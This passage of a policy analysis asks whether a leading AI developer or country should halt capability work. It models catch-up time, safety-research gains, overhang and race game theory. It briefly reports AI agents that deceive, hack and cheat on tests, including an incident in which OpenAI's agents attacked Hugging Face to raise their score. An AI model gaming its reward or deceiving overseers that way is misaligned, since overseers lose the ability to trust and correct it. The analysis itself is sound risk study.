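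Public tests can also overstate the ability of a model whose developer has prepared for them. On a well-known public set of programming problems, GLM-5.2 scored 75 percent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 81. On PortBench, an unpublished CAISI test in which models rewrite programs in a different programming language, they scored 42 and 78. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 on coding, but CAISI found it significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench. The gap may be wider on PortBench simply because the test is harder, but that would also be a reason to prefer it for telling strong models apart. However, outsiders can't check an unpublished test, and CAISI belongs to one of the two governments in the race.

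The measured gap between rivals depends on the task as well as the test. When Moonshot AI, another Beijing company, released Kimi K3 on July 16, Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) reported that it had "all but erased" the American lead. It had climbed above Anthropic's and OpenAI's models in tests of front-end coding, the work of building the visible part of a website. A week later, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute, found that it trailed the best American models in hacking, which matters more to someone worried about catastrophe. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, while the best American models completed 28.5. In 41 attempts to exploit flaws in a browser engine, it never gained the ability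 to run its own code on the target, while the best American models did so about 20 times.

The gap between rivals and the leader varies even within cybersecurity. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports Z.ai's own figures for its August model, GLM-5.3. The model scored slightly higher than Anthropic's Mythos 5 at finding flaws (84.5 percent against 83.8) but much lower at turning flaws into working attacks (54.4 percent against 78.0).

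Turning any of these scores into months requires another choice. As scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, companies release models in jumps, so a follower's model rarely has an exact American equivalent. An analyst can match it with the next American model above or below it, or draw a smooth line through the leaders' scores. For example, the Chinese company Alibaba released Qwen3-Max in late September 2025. Its score on Epoch AI's index fell between those of American models released on March 31 and April 16 of that year, putting it five to six months behind. Two months later, in November, Google released Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 8.7 points higher than Qwen3-Max. At 14 points a year, that put Qwen3-Max about seven and a half months behind the frontier.

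All the estimates are limited to models that developers let outsiders test, and Anthropic had Claude Mythos before the public knew it existed. China is therefore probably further behind the best internal American models than the published lag, unless Chinese companies hold back equally strong models. A halt would freeze the American frontier at those internal models, and Chinese companies would have to reach them without being able to buy access and copy their answers.

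### What the measured lag implies

Most estimates of the lag for 2026 lie between four and eight months, the same range the AI Futures Project assumed. Nobody has measured the share of Chinese progress that comes from diffusion. In the simple version of Gan's model, catch-up time equals the lag multiplied by −ln(1 − p) / p, where p is that share at the moment of the halt.

| Measured lag | Catch-up time with no diffusion | With 50% diffusion | With 80% diffusion |
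|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 4 months | 5.5 months | 8 months |
| 6 months | 6 months | 8.3 months | 12 months |
| 8 months | 8 months | 11 months | 16 months |

The published lags are thus compatible with catch-up times of four to 16 months. Knowing where Chinese progress comes from would narrow this range more than a more precise estimate of the lag would. Similarly, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* that people planning a slowdown should ask what the gap would look like if American companies slowed.

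The evidence on how fast rivals would catch up is indirect. The newsletter Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* remarks that American companies have a commanding lead in resources but can't seem to pull away in capability. Heavy copying would explain this, because it lets a follower with few chips keep pace. So would efficient research, and Bloomberg Intelligence describes the Chinese approach as leaner. If the leader halted, a follower that relied on copying would slow down as it approached the leader's level, while one that relied on its own efficient research would pass that level without slowing.

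### Gaps between American companies

The leading American companies are much closer to one another, and which one leads depends on the test. In CAISI's July results, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 beat Anthropic's Mythos Preview on a set of hacking puzzles, by 70.5 percent to 65.6. Mythos Preview did better at building working attacks, by 57.2 to 40.7, and the difference between the two on PortBench was within the margin of error.

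Epoch AI's index shows something similar for the end of 2025, when Google's best model scored 154, OpenAI's 152 and Anthropic's 150. At 14 points a year, the gap between first and third is about three and a half months, and the ranges of uncertainty overlap. A single company that halts may not be the leader, and if it is, its lead is probably a few months at most. American rivals would probably take about as long as the raw lag to catch up, or even less, because they have large research programmes and plenty of chips of their own.

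### What sets the follower's speed

A follower's supply of chips limits how much research it can do itself. The United States restricts sales of its most advanced chips to China, but Chinese companies have also rented them in foreign data centres. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on November 19 aims to close this route by requiring licences. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports, citing people familiar with the matter, that Moonshot expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses its overseas computing power entirely. The forecast comes from an affected company, but if it is roughly right, Moonshot depends on foreign data centres for much of its speed. Chips are also smuggled past the controls. tilmanr and Schaeffer count these among the sources of Chinese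 capability that derive from the United States, but in Gan's model they belong with the follower's own research because they are hardware rather than ideas.

In distillation, a developer puts many questions to a more capable model and trains its own model to produce similar answers. This can save much of the cost of discovering how to get such answers. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) notes that wider use of distillation could undercut the chip restrictions. Seth's *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (2026) reported in July that Anthropic has said the same and asked for tighter export controls. Anthropic would gain from restrictions on its competitors, so its word alone would be weak evidence.

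Better evidence comes from what happened when American companies began to block distillation. Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, a much larger model, in November. It missed that date, partly because OpenAI and Anthropic had improved their defences against distillation, according to one of The Business Times' sources. The new chip rule could push the release into 2027. If the source is right, a leading Chinese developer was relying on answers from American models to build its next flagship. But in the same week Z.ai released GLM-5.4, and it says a new design lets the model match others about three or four times its size. If that is true, Z.ai can also make progress on its own. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*, reports that the chip controls and the crackdown on distillation may leave Chinese models up to nine months behind.

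Espionage is harder to assess, because a successful theft may never be detected. Stolen research could save a follower months of experiments, and a stolen copy of a finished model would let it catch up at once. Gan's law doesn't describe such a theft, since it assumes that diffusion is a steady flow. Two other channels on tilmanr and Schaeffer's list are researchers who return to China from American companies and the purchase of reinforcement-learning environments, the practice tasks on which developers train their models. Chinese researchers can also use American models to help with their work, much as Anthropic's engineers do.

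A halt would affect these sources very differently. The table supposes that every American developer stops capability work but keeps selling its existing models.

| Source of the follower's progress | What happens after the halt | What could restrict it |
|---|---|---|
| Its own researchers and Chinese-made chips | Continues | Controls on chipmaking equipment |
| American chips, including smuggled ones and those in foreign data centres | Continues | Export controls and their enforcement |
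| Distillation | Continues up to the level of the best model on sale | Blocking suspicious accounts, or withdrawing the model |
| Published research | Old papers remain useful, but new capability papers stop | Secrecy before the halt |
| Espionage and departing staff | Existing secrets and unreleased models can still leak | Better security |
| American models as research assistants | Continues at the current level | Limits on access |

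A halt therefore cuts off almost nothing at first. It ends the supply of new ideas and models, but the follower slows down only as it uses up the old ones. The leader would have to stop the remaining leaks separately, which it could do without halting.

Gan estimates how much such measures would add to the 12-month catch-up time. Halving the rate of diffusion, which represents better security around ideas and models, adds 2.9 months. Of the two changes that represent restrictions on chips, cutting the speed of the follower's own research by a quarter adds 1.5 months, and halving the growth of its research capacity adds 1.3. Gan doesn't model the cost or feasibility of any of these measures, so the figures don't show which is most worth pursuing.

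The effect of halving diffusion depends heavily on timing. Those 2.9 months come from halving it when the gap is still six months. If the leader halved it well before halting and carried on at full speed until then, the gap would also widen. In the simple version of the model, the gap would eventually double, and so would the catch-up time, from 12 months to 24. Getting halfway to that wider gap would take about ten months, so a country that wanted the option of a long halt would have to start on security well in advance.

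The table would also look different if only one company halted. Chinese developers could still learn from the American companies that hadn't stopped, so diffusion wouldn't fade as it does in Gan's model. They would reach the halted company's level sooner than his law predicts and could then keep copying from whichever company was still ahead.

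## What the extra time buys and what it stores up

A halt makes the leader safer only if researchers use the time well. In the formula's example, a halt cuts the leader's risk from 20 to 12 percent. A real halt could do much better or much worse, depending on how fast safety research advances and what piles up before capability work resumes.

### What researchers could do with the time

Amodei says that studying the dangers of advanced AI with 2023 models was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can act as agents, deceive and hack, so researchers can provoke dangerous behavior, look for its causes and test remedies. He considers these models an almost endless source of valuable material for this research.

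In its June statement, Anthropic also asked for the option of a pause to give "societal structures and alignment research" time to keep up, as quoted in the Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic Tries to Revive the AI Pause* (2026). The Internet Governance Project disputes the underlying fear that self-improving software will lead to an autonomous, all-powerful system. If the project is right, there is less danger for the extra time to reduce.

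A company that halted could move its capability researchers to alignment and products rather than fire them, as Irving (2026) proposes in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*. AI could also do much of the safety work. Carlsmith thinks this would help a great deal, because human alignment researchers are scarce and slow, but adds that the AIs would need time too. A halt would free computing power to run them, though they would be no more capable than the models that existed when it began.

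Those existing models would remain dangerous during the halt. Gan distinguishes state hazard, the danger of having a model of a given capability in use, from step hazard, the danger of training a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows. State hazard builds up with every month of use, and step hazard with every gain in capability. Safety knowledge, S, reduces both:

Danger per month = (state hazard + step hazard × speed of progress) × e^(−S)

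When capability work stops, the speed of progress falls to zero and the step hazard disappears at once, but the state hazard remains and shrinks only as researchers learn more.

### A simulated halt

Gan's simulation begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed this takes 18 months. The leader's programme alone has a 75 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, a figure Gan treats as the upper end of a range. State and step hazard contribute equally to this risk.

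The effect of a halt is easiest to see if the leader stops for a year at the start, continues its ordinary safety research, and then resumes its old timetable:

1. Without the halt, the monthly dangers add up to a cumulative hazard of 1.39. The chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−1.39), or 75 percent.
2. The halt itself adds only 0.02 to the hazard, because the models in use are still fairly weak.
3. The year of research adds 1.03 to S, which multiplies all the later hazard by e^(−1.03), or 0.36. The original 1.39 falls to 0.49.
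4. The total is 0.51, and the chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−0.51), or 40 percent.

Gan set the model's speed of safety research to produce that 40 percent. The figure is the AI Futures Project's judgement about a different policy, in which a government caps the risk that each company may run. The simulations therefore show what a halt would achieve if safety research were this productive, but they provide no evidence that it is.

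The full simulations add a racing follower and let computing power keep growing. The table gives the percent chance of a catastrophe anywhere in the world.

| What the leader does while the follower races | Total | Caused by the leader | Caused by the follower | Total if the first finisher does not end the danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Races too | 80 | 67 | 13 | 99 |
| Races, but gives safety 25% of its computing power instead of 5% | 57 | 41 | 16 | 99 |
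| Halts for 12 months and gives the freed computing power to customers | 71 | 53 | 18 | 96 |
| Halts for 12 months and gives it to safety research | 29 | 19 | 10 | 94 |
| Slows down, with 5% for capability research and 25% for safety | 41 | 11 | 31 | 86 |
| Keeps its monthly risk under a ceiling | 97 | 49 | 47 | 99 |
| Uses only older models for its research | 87 | 51 | 36 | 97 |

Most of the benefit of the halt comes from the safety research. A leader that halts but spends the year serving customers lowers the total from 80 to 71 percent, partly because Gan assumes that half of ordinary safety learning needs no computing power of its own. A leader that never slows down but spends five times as much on safety lowers it to 57 percent. Combining the extra time with the research lowers it to 29 percent.

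If both countries halt for the year, the total risk is 27 percent, hardly lower than if the leader halts alone. The follower in this model is weak on its own. When only the leader halts, the follower needs the whole year to reach the level where the leader stopped, at which models are still comparatively safe, and it falls behind again when the leader restarts. A joint halt is more valuable because it can last longer. The leader can't stop alone for more than 12 months without being overtaken, while a joint halt of 36 months lowers the total risk to 2.3 percent.

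The simulation also leaves out d, the term in the formula for the harm of a rival's safe victory. The omission matters little when the leader still finishes first, as it does here. But a follower with as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, so a year-long halt would lose the lead with more than seven months left.

### Why some slowdowns raise the total risk

Two of the rules in the table, the risk ceiling and the R&D-model lag, make the world more dangerous than an open race does. The ceiling caps the leader's monthly risk, and the lag lets the leader do research only with the model it had a certain number of months earlier. When no follower is included, the ceiling lowers the leader's own risk from 75 to 65 percent, and the lag lowers it to 68. When a follower is racing, the ceiling raises the total risk from 80 to 97 percent, and the lag raises it to 87.

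Timing causes the reversal. At full speed, the leader crosses the second half of the capability scale in about three months, and three quarters of its risk comes from that half. A risk ceiling slows the leader mostly there, so it spends much longer at high capability and the follower has time to catch up. The follower has no ceiling and learns about safety half as fast, so its share of the total risk rises from 13 points to 47.

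A halt at the start avoids this because neither country has highly capable models yet. In Gan's equations, a leader that stops for a year at the start and moves its capability research into safety has about a 1 percent chance of a catastrophe during the halt. If it stops halfway up the scale instead, its own models alone create about a 23 percent chance.

The waiting period in Amodei's proposed law closely resembles the lag in Gan's simulation. The simulation is a poor guide to the effect of a 60-day wait, because its result depends on the length of the lag and on the follower never changing its plans. But it gives a reason to combine such a rule with measures that slow the follower, as Amodei would with export controls.

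All of this assumes that the first country to finish ends the danger from both countries. Without that assumption, a race ends in catastrophe 99 percent of the time, and the leader's year-long halt lowers that only to 94 percent. The ceiling and the lag are then no worse than racing.

Sharing safety research becomes much more important in that case. If the follower adopts half of the leader's safety progress but nobody halts, the chance is also 94 percent. With both the halt and the sharing, it falls to 47 percent. The halt gives the leader time to learn how to make AI safer, but the follower's programme becomes safer only if the leader shares what it learns. A leader that halted but kept its safety research secret to protect its lead would lose most of the benefit.

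### Would safety research stall?

The AI researcher Nora Belrose made the best-known case against a pause in 2023, in *AI pause will likely backfire*. She argues mainly that alignment depends on feedback. Researchers try a method on a model, see what goes wrong and correct it. A pause would have limited them to models no stronger than GPT-4, OpenAI's best at the time, and she thought developers could already align those fairly well. She expected progress on alignment to stall and plausible but false theories to become orthodoxy because nobody could test them.

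Her evidence was the period before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, which she calls the last "pause". Alignment researchers had nothing resembling a general intelligence to study, so they worked mainly on theory. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, then at the forefront, has since said that its efforts failed. This shows how a lack of capable models holds back alignment research, but a halt wouldn't take away the models that researchers already have. Researchers in 2026 would still have agents that cheat on tests and break into other companies' computers, which would give them plenty of failures to correct.

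Part of Belrose's objection still holds. Some failures may appear only in stronger models, so research on existing ones would not reveal them. If most of the danger comes from such failures, each month of safety research achieves less as a halt goes on, whereas in Gan's model every month is equally useful.

Belrose also argued that safety and capability research are almost inseparable. Training models on human feedback, for example, made them less harmful and much more useful. A halt might therefore forbid valuable safety work if it is strict, or let capability research continue as "safety work" if it is loose. Irving answers that a single company can define the halt in terms of its own teams and projects, which is easier than defining one for a whole industry.

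Belrose was optimistic about alignment itself, which would make even a successful halt less valuable. Developers can inspect and adjust every value in a neural network, and she argued that training would almost surely remove a secret plan to harm people, since such a plan does nothing to improve the model's answers. The July attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents were trying to raise their score, exposes a weakness in this argument. Training favours whatever raises a model's score, so nobody can rely on it to remove bad behaviour that the score rewards.

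### The jump when a halt ends

Belrose's other main fear was a sudden jump in capability. If each generation of AI is only a little stronger than the last, developers can use well-tested models to help align new ones. A halt interrupts AI research but not chipmaking. She estimated that the computing power available for a given price doubles every two and a half years, which would make AI systems 16 times faster after ten years and 256 times faster after 20. If the halt ended all at once, developers could use the whole improvement immediately.

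At that rate, the increase over one year is only about a third. A short halt causes a large overhang only if companies also keep buying chips and building data centres. Gan assumes that they do, that installed computing power doubles every six months, and that quadrupling it doubles the speed of research. The next table shows the results under these assumptions for a leader that halts at the start of the simulation and then returns to full speed.

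| Length of the halt | Speed of research on restarting | Time from restart to the final level | Net delay in reaching the final level |
|---|---|---|---|
| No halt | Normal | 18 months | None |
| 12 months | 2 times normal | 11.2 months | 5.2 months |
| 24 months | 4 times normal | 6.5 months | 12.5 months |
| 36 months | 8 times normal | 3.6 months | 21.6 months |

Overhang thus cancels more than half of the delay from a year-long halt. The halt still lowers risk in the simulation because the year of safety research comes before the rush. But the model favors halts in one respect, because it counts step hazard per unit of capability gained. Making the same gain in four months instead of 18 is more dangerous in the model only because researchers learn less along the way. Belrose fears that speed itself adds danger, because developers have less time to notice and correct a problem before the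 next model arrives. Adding that effect would make a long halt with an abrupt end look worse.

A gradual restart would avoid much of the jump, but a country that had halted alone might not have time for one. Its rival would keep advancing, and political pressure to return to full speed would grow as the rival got closer. The danger from overhang is therefore greatest when a halt leaves out a strong rival.

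Research ideas can accumulate during a halt, as chips can. Carlsmith points out that governments can monitor computing power more easily than research on algorithms, the methods developers use to train and run models. If that research continued, any chips that escaped the halt would support steadily more capable AI.

There are few clear historical examples of overhang. One candidate is naval building between the world wars. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the battleships and aircraft carriers of the main naval powers until the end of 1936. It did not restrain progress in aircraft design. Designers replaced biplanes with faster monoplanes that had larger engines, which made carriers far more useful and changed which ships were worth building. The United States entered the Second World War with seven large carriers and one small one. It then built 141 more, most of them small, but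 only ten battleships.

But the war explains most of that surge, since a country at war with Japan would have built many ships whether or not a treaty had limited it earlier. The data on other navies are too unreliable to show whether they had a similar surge. Land speed records are a somewhat closer match because they rose quickly after a lull. However, the faster pace did not last, and few people were working on them. None of these cases is close to a controlled test of what would happen in AI.

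Belrose argued that slow progress was the default and that a pause would disrupt it. Since then, METR has found a speed-up at Anthropic, which makes rapid progress look possible even without a halt. A halt followed by a jump may still be worse than a steady slowdown, but continuing without a halt no longer offers the gradual path she wanted to protect.

### Halting now or later

Even people who expect a halt to be necessary may want to delay it. A leader can use up its lead only once, and if it stops early, it may have no lead left when the models become truly dangerous. By then, the public may also be unwilling to accept further sacrifices. Researchers should also learn more from models that are closer to the dangerous ones. The same reasoning is behind the idea that a leading AI company should save its lead for a late pause.

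In Gan's main simulation, the leader does best to halt immediately. Waiting also shrinks the lead, since the catch-up time falls from 12 months to as little as 9.9 during a full-speed race. But the model assumes that a month of safety research is equally productive at every level of capability, which removes one of the main reasons to wait. The result also depends on the pace of progress. If the climb to the final level takes 36 months instead of 18, the best time to halt is almost 15 months after the start, and the total chance of catastrophe rises from 29 percent to 49 percent.

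A late halt also requires someone to recognise the right moment and act. If the second half of the climb lasts three months, a government that debates for two of them has missed most of its chance. Jurkovic (2026), in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, argues that the time for a late halt has come. He expects AI to automate and dramatically accelerate AI research in 2027, and thinks superintelligence might follow in early 2028 if nobody slows down. He says that in many of the cases where the leading company fails to solve alignment in time, avoiding catastrophe would require a pause or aggressive pacing within the next six to twelve months.

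Amodei also thinks slowing down matters most in this period, but he wants pacing rather than a halt. The case for saving a halt for later was much stronger in 2023, when researchers had little to learn from the available models and the dangerous ones seemed further off. Those who still want to wait have to explain how they would recognise a better time.

### When waiting stops paying

Damon Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) treats the length of a delay as a trade-off. Deploying a powerful AI becomes safer each year, but humanity may go extinct from some other cause while it waits. The same reasoning works for a leader that fears a rival. Suppose deployment now carries a risk p, and this risk falls at a rate f per year. Each year there is also a chance g that something else happens first, at a cost c. A year of waiting saves about f × p and loses about g × (c − p), so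 waiting pays as long as:

p > (g × c) / (f + g)

In Binder's example, the deployment risk falls by 10 percent a year, and the yearly chance of extinction from other causes is 0.1 percent. If extinction counts as a loss of 1, waiting is better than deploying until the deployment risk is down to about 1 percent. If the risk began at 20 percent, humanity would wait about 30 years.

A rival changes this. Suppose it has a 10 percent chance of finishing first each year, and its victory would mean a loss of 0.51, as in the earlier example. At Binder's rate of progress, waiting is worthwhile only while the leader's own risk is above about 25 percent, so a leader whose risk was 20 percent should go ahead at once. But in Gan's model, a year of ordinary safety research cuts later danger by 64 percent, and at that rate the same leader should wait until its risk is below 5 percent. Neither rate has been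 measured. Two people could agree about the rival and still disagree about whether to wait because they expect safety research to progress at different speeds.

The formula also shows why some people are impatient even without a rival. Binder notes that most actors care more about their own survival, or that of their ideals or descendants, than about humanity's, so they accept larger risks. Someone who has a 1 percent chance of dying each year, and hopes advanced AI will prevent their death, would stop waiting once the risk from deploying it fell to about 9 percent.

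### The fear that a halt would never end

Some critics fear most that work would never resume after a pause. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, wolajacy (2026) argues that investment drives most short-term AI progress and depends on momentum, so a pause would scare investors away and restarting would be difficult. On this view, never developing superintelligence would be worse than even a moderate risk of extinction.

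This prediction is hard to reconcile with the fear of overhang. If investment collapsed, companies would stop adding to their data centres, so little unused computing power would build up and progress might resume slowly. If investment continued, a sudden jump would be more likely but a permanent halt much less so. A critic can worry about either outcome, but the two are unlikely to happen together.

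Matthew Barnett's *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* looks at past moratoriums. Some ended quickly, including the voluntary 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA research, which combines genetic material from different sources, and the 2014 moratorium on experiments that make viruses more dangerous. Others became indefinite bans. Barnett considers an indefinite AI pause somewhat plausible and probably harmful on balance. He thinks campaigners make it more likely when they ask for a pause without saying how it would end. None of his examples involved a technology with as much money and military interest behind it as AI.

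The AI-risk researcher Katja Grace (2026) argues in *Live disagreements with people around me* that the risk of a very long halt is low, because forever is a long time and people are unlikely to forget about a technology that could do them so much good. She compares the worry to being on fire and refusing to let anyone put out the flames in case you can never get warm again. She also thinks the harm from too much regulation is tiny compared with the harm from too little. wolajacy would reject her claim about regulation, because it treats a lost future as a much smaller harm than extinction.

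The fear that a halt would become permanent applies mainly to a global one, which could last as long as every government kept supporting it. In a partial halt, developers outside the agreement keep improving their models, and each advance gives those inside another reason to resume. A country that halted alone would be more likely to restart before finishing its safety research than to stay halted forever.

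## Whether rivals slow down, carry on or speed up

Gan's simulations, like most arguments against a one-sided halt, assume that the follower keeps racing whatever the leader does. A real rival might also stop, or it might speed up to take advantage of the halt. Its choice depends on what it could gain by racing alone and on whether it believes the halt is genuine.

### The prisoner's dilemma and the coordination game

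Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use the payoffs below for two countries deciding whether to race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as good as the most competent humans at every mental task. Only the ranking of the numbers matters.

| What the countries do | Prisoner's dilemma | Coordination game |
|---|---|---|
| Both stop | 3 each | 5 each |
| One races alone | 4 for the racer, 0 for the other | 3 for the racer, 0 for the other |
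| Both race | 2 each | 1 each |

In the prisoner's dilemma, each country does better by racing, whatever the other does. If its rival stops, it gets 4 by racing and 3 by stopping. If its rival races, it gets 2 by racing and 0 by stopping. Both countries therefore race and get 2, although each would get 3 if both stopped. A country that halts alone gets 0, and its rival still races.

In the coordination game, a country whose rival stops gets 5 by stopping too and 3 by racing. If the rival races, the country gets 1 by racing and 0 by stopping. Stopping together and racing together are therefore both stable, and game theorists call this a stag hunt or a trust dilemma. With these payoffs, a country should stop if it thinks its rival is more than one-third likely to stop. If the rival can see the halt before choosing, its best reply is to stop too.

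People who say that a halt is self-defeating are assuming the first game. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum get from it to the second game in three steps. They lower the payoff from racing together from 2 to 1 because haste makes catastrophe more likely. They lower the payoff from racing alone from 4 to 3 because the winner may not be able to dominate the loser. Then they raise the payoff from stopping together from 3 to 5 because cooperation would further reduce the dangers, including the danger of war. The first step doesn't change anyone's choice. The second makes racing alone and stopping together equally good, and the third makes stopping together better. A sceptic can therefore accept everything they say about the dangers of racing together and still think that racing alone is better than stopping together.

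### How dangerous AI must be for a rival to follow

The forum post *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* derives the payoffs from the chance of disaster. Let V be the value of winning safely, H the harm if AI escapes control, and p the chance that it does. If neither country builds superintelligence, both get 0. A country whose rival has stopped can expect (1 − p) × V − p × H from racing alone. It should stop too if that is below 0, which means:

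p > V / (V + H)

p has to be above 50 percent if disaster is as bad as victory is good, above 10 percent if disaster is nine times as bad, and above 1 percent if it is 99 times as bad. The harm of losing isn't in the formula because a country can't lose to a rival that has stopped.

The more a country fears losing, the more confident it needs to be that its rival will also stop, even when both would prefer to stop together. Suppose that the two are evenly matched, the chance of disaster, p, is 20 percent, and disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good. If losing is as bad as winning is good, the post's model implies that a country should stop when it is more than 44 percent confident that its rival will. If losing is twice as bad, it needs to be more than 55 percent confident.

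*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes the heads of two leading AI developers at the World Economic Forum in January. Asked whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too, Hassabis answered, "I think so." Amodei said he would also prefer that, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. Neither man risked anything by saying this, and company heads don't speak for governments.

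Katzke and Futerman (2024) think that governments are in a trust dilemma too. They argue that a government that races because it expects superintelligence to bring a decisive military advantage should also expect the race to increase the risks of great-power war, loss of control and damage to liberal democracy. Models published by RAND, an American policy research organisation, emphasise different factors. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, includes the returns that countries earn along the way and their beliefs about the costs and timing of AGI. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, finds that conditions for cooperation could arise when the model includes risks that accumulate over time, such as misuse and misalignment.

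### When a pause serves a country's own interest

The model by Roussel and colleagues, which appeared earlier for its results on pausing alone, also covers a country whose rival pauses. It has four main parameters:

- The capability gap determines L, the chance that the rival wins if both countries make the same choice.
- The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0, where losing safely is as good as winning, to 1, where the winner takes everything.
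- C is the cost of uncontrolled superintelligence, measured against a safe victory worth 1.
- Technological uncertainty, σ, determines how much a difference in speed matters. A small σ makes the faster country much more likely to win.

A "pause" here means taking every precaution. Racing provides a speed advantage B, which is its 15 percent risk of catastrophe divided by σ. Pausing is the better reply to a rival that pauses if:

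C ≥ (W / 0.15) × (1 − e^(−B)) × L − 1

It is the better reply to a rival that races if:

C ≥ (0.85 × W / 0.15) × (e^B − 1) × L − 1

For evenly matched countries with W at 1 and σ at 0.1, the first threshold is about 1.6 and the second about 8.9. A catastrophe twice as bad as victory is good would therefore be enough to sustain a mutual pause, but far from enough to make either country pause alone.

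Both thresholds can be converted to d, the harm of a rival's safe victory as a share of the harm of catastrophe. In this model, d = W / (1 + C). The table's last two rows describe a leader and a follower. The leader would win 90 percent of the time if both countries made the same choice.

| Country | Should pause if its rival pauses | Should pause even if its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly matched, σ = 0.2 | d below 0.57 | d below 0.32 |
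| Evenly matched, σ = 0.1 | d below 0.39 | d below 0.10 |
| Leader, σ = 0.1 | At any d up to 1 | d below 0.51 |
| Follower, σ = 0.1 | d below 0.21 | d below 0.06 |

Between the two limits in either of the first two rows, the countries are in a coordination game, which the paper calls Trust. Above the higher limit, both race. The last two rows are less favourable to a one-sided halt. If both countries set d at 0.3, the leader should pause whatever the follower does, but the follower should race to take advantage of the pause, an outcome the paper calls Subversion. A large lead makes the leader more willing to stop and the follower less willing to join it, because the follower would probably lose a contest in which both were careful.

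Opponents of a unilateral halt could reasonably cite this result, but it depends on the follower's own view of the danger. In the model, Chinese leaders would follow if they thought an American victory would be only a fifth as bad as losing control of AI.

### Cutting corners to win

A rival can also speed up by dropping its precautions. Much of this worry comes from a model that Armstrong and colleagues built in 2013. In the model, each team gets a random capability between 0 and a maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. The probability that this AI is safe equals the winning team's safety level.

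Enmity measures how much a team minds another team's safe victory. At 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The model's formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Maximum capability | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
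| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In this model, dropping every precaution adds one point to a team's score. Teams take fewer risks when capabilities vary widely, because that point is less likely to decide the race, and more risks when there is more enmity between them. Knowledge of capabilities is dangerous because a team that knows it is behind can see how much safety it would have to give up to win.

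Teams in this model can't halt, but it can be used to illustrate how a halt could backfire. When every team knows every other team's capability, the winner's safety level equals its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With enmity at 1, a leader that is 0.8 points ahead has a 20 percent chance of causing a disaster. If it halts and loses half of its lead, the chance rises to 60 percent once it restarts. But a real halt might make precautions easier or more effective, which the model leaves out.

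The result about information depends on the assumption that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, add luck. A decisiveness parameter in their model sets how reliably the higher score wins. A country half a point ahead wins 62 percent of the time when the parameter is 1 and more than 99 percent of the time when it is 10. Countries that learn about each other's capabilities may find that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are close and sacrifice safety to win. The second effect dominates only when small leads are highly decisive. Otherwise, public knowledge makes the race safer than private knowledge. A race in their model is also more dangerous when the eventual loser has more influence on overall safety, which is a reason to worry about a follower whose programme stays dangerous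 after it has lost.

Hostility also affects what a laggard does. In Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), a laggard that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, uses a risky technology only if it catches up with the leader. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues' summary of that model, a larger gap between the countries raises the risk when hostility is high and lowers it when hostility is low. Between bitter rivals, a big lead may therefore prompt the laggard to take the risk that the leader hoped to prevent.

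### Why a leader might wait for its follower

In most of the models above, countries choose once. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can change speed at any time, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (a full race). Safety research advances at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. Only once the most advanced model gets ahead of safety research do both companies face a hazard, a continuing chance of a disaster that would end their profits. A company's own progress raises its profits at the rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at a smaller rate, β.

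What the companies do depends on how the hazard compares with two cutoffs:

| Hazard | Stable behaviour | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g) × (α − β) | Racing | Racing together is more profitable than pacing together, despite the danger |
| Between the cutoffs | Racing or pacing | Both prefer to pace together, but racing is the best reply to a rival that always races |
| Above (1 − g) × α | Pacing | Slowing down pays even against a rival that always races |

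The factor 1 − g is how much faster a racing company moves than safety research. If both companies race, each gains from its own progress and loses from its rival's, so the lower cutoff contains α − β. A company that slows down while its rival races gives up its own gains but still loses from its rival's progress, so the upper cutoff contains only α. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. Faster safety research lowers both cutoffs, because a company gives up less speed by keeping pace with it.

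The middle row describes a coordination game rather than a classic prisoner's dilemma. Each company sees the other's moves and can respond immediately, so neither can keep the advantage of racing alone for long.

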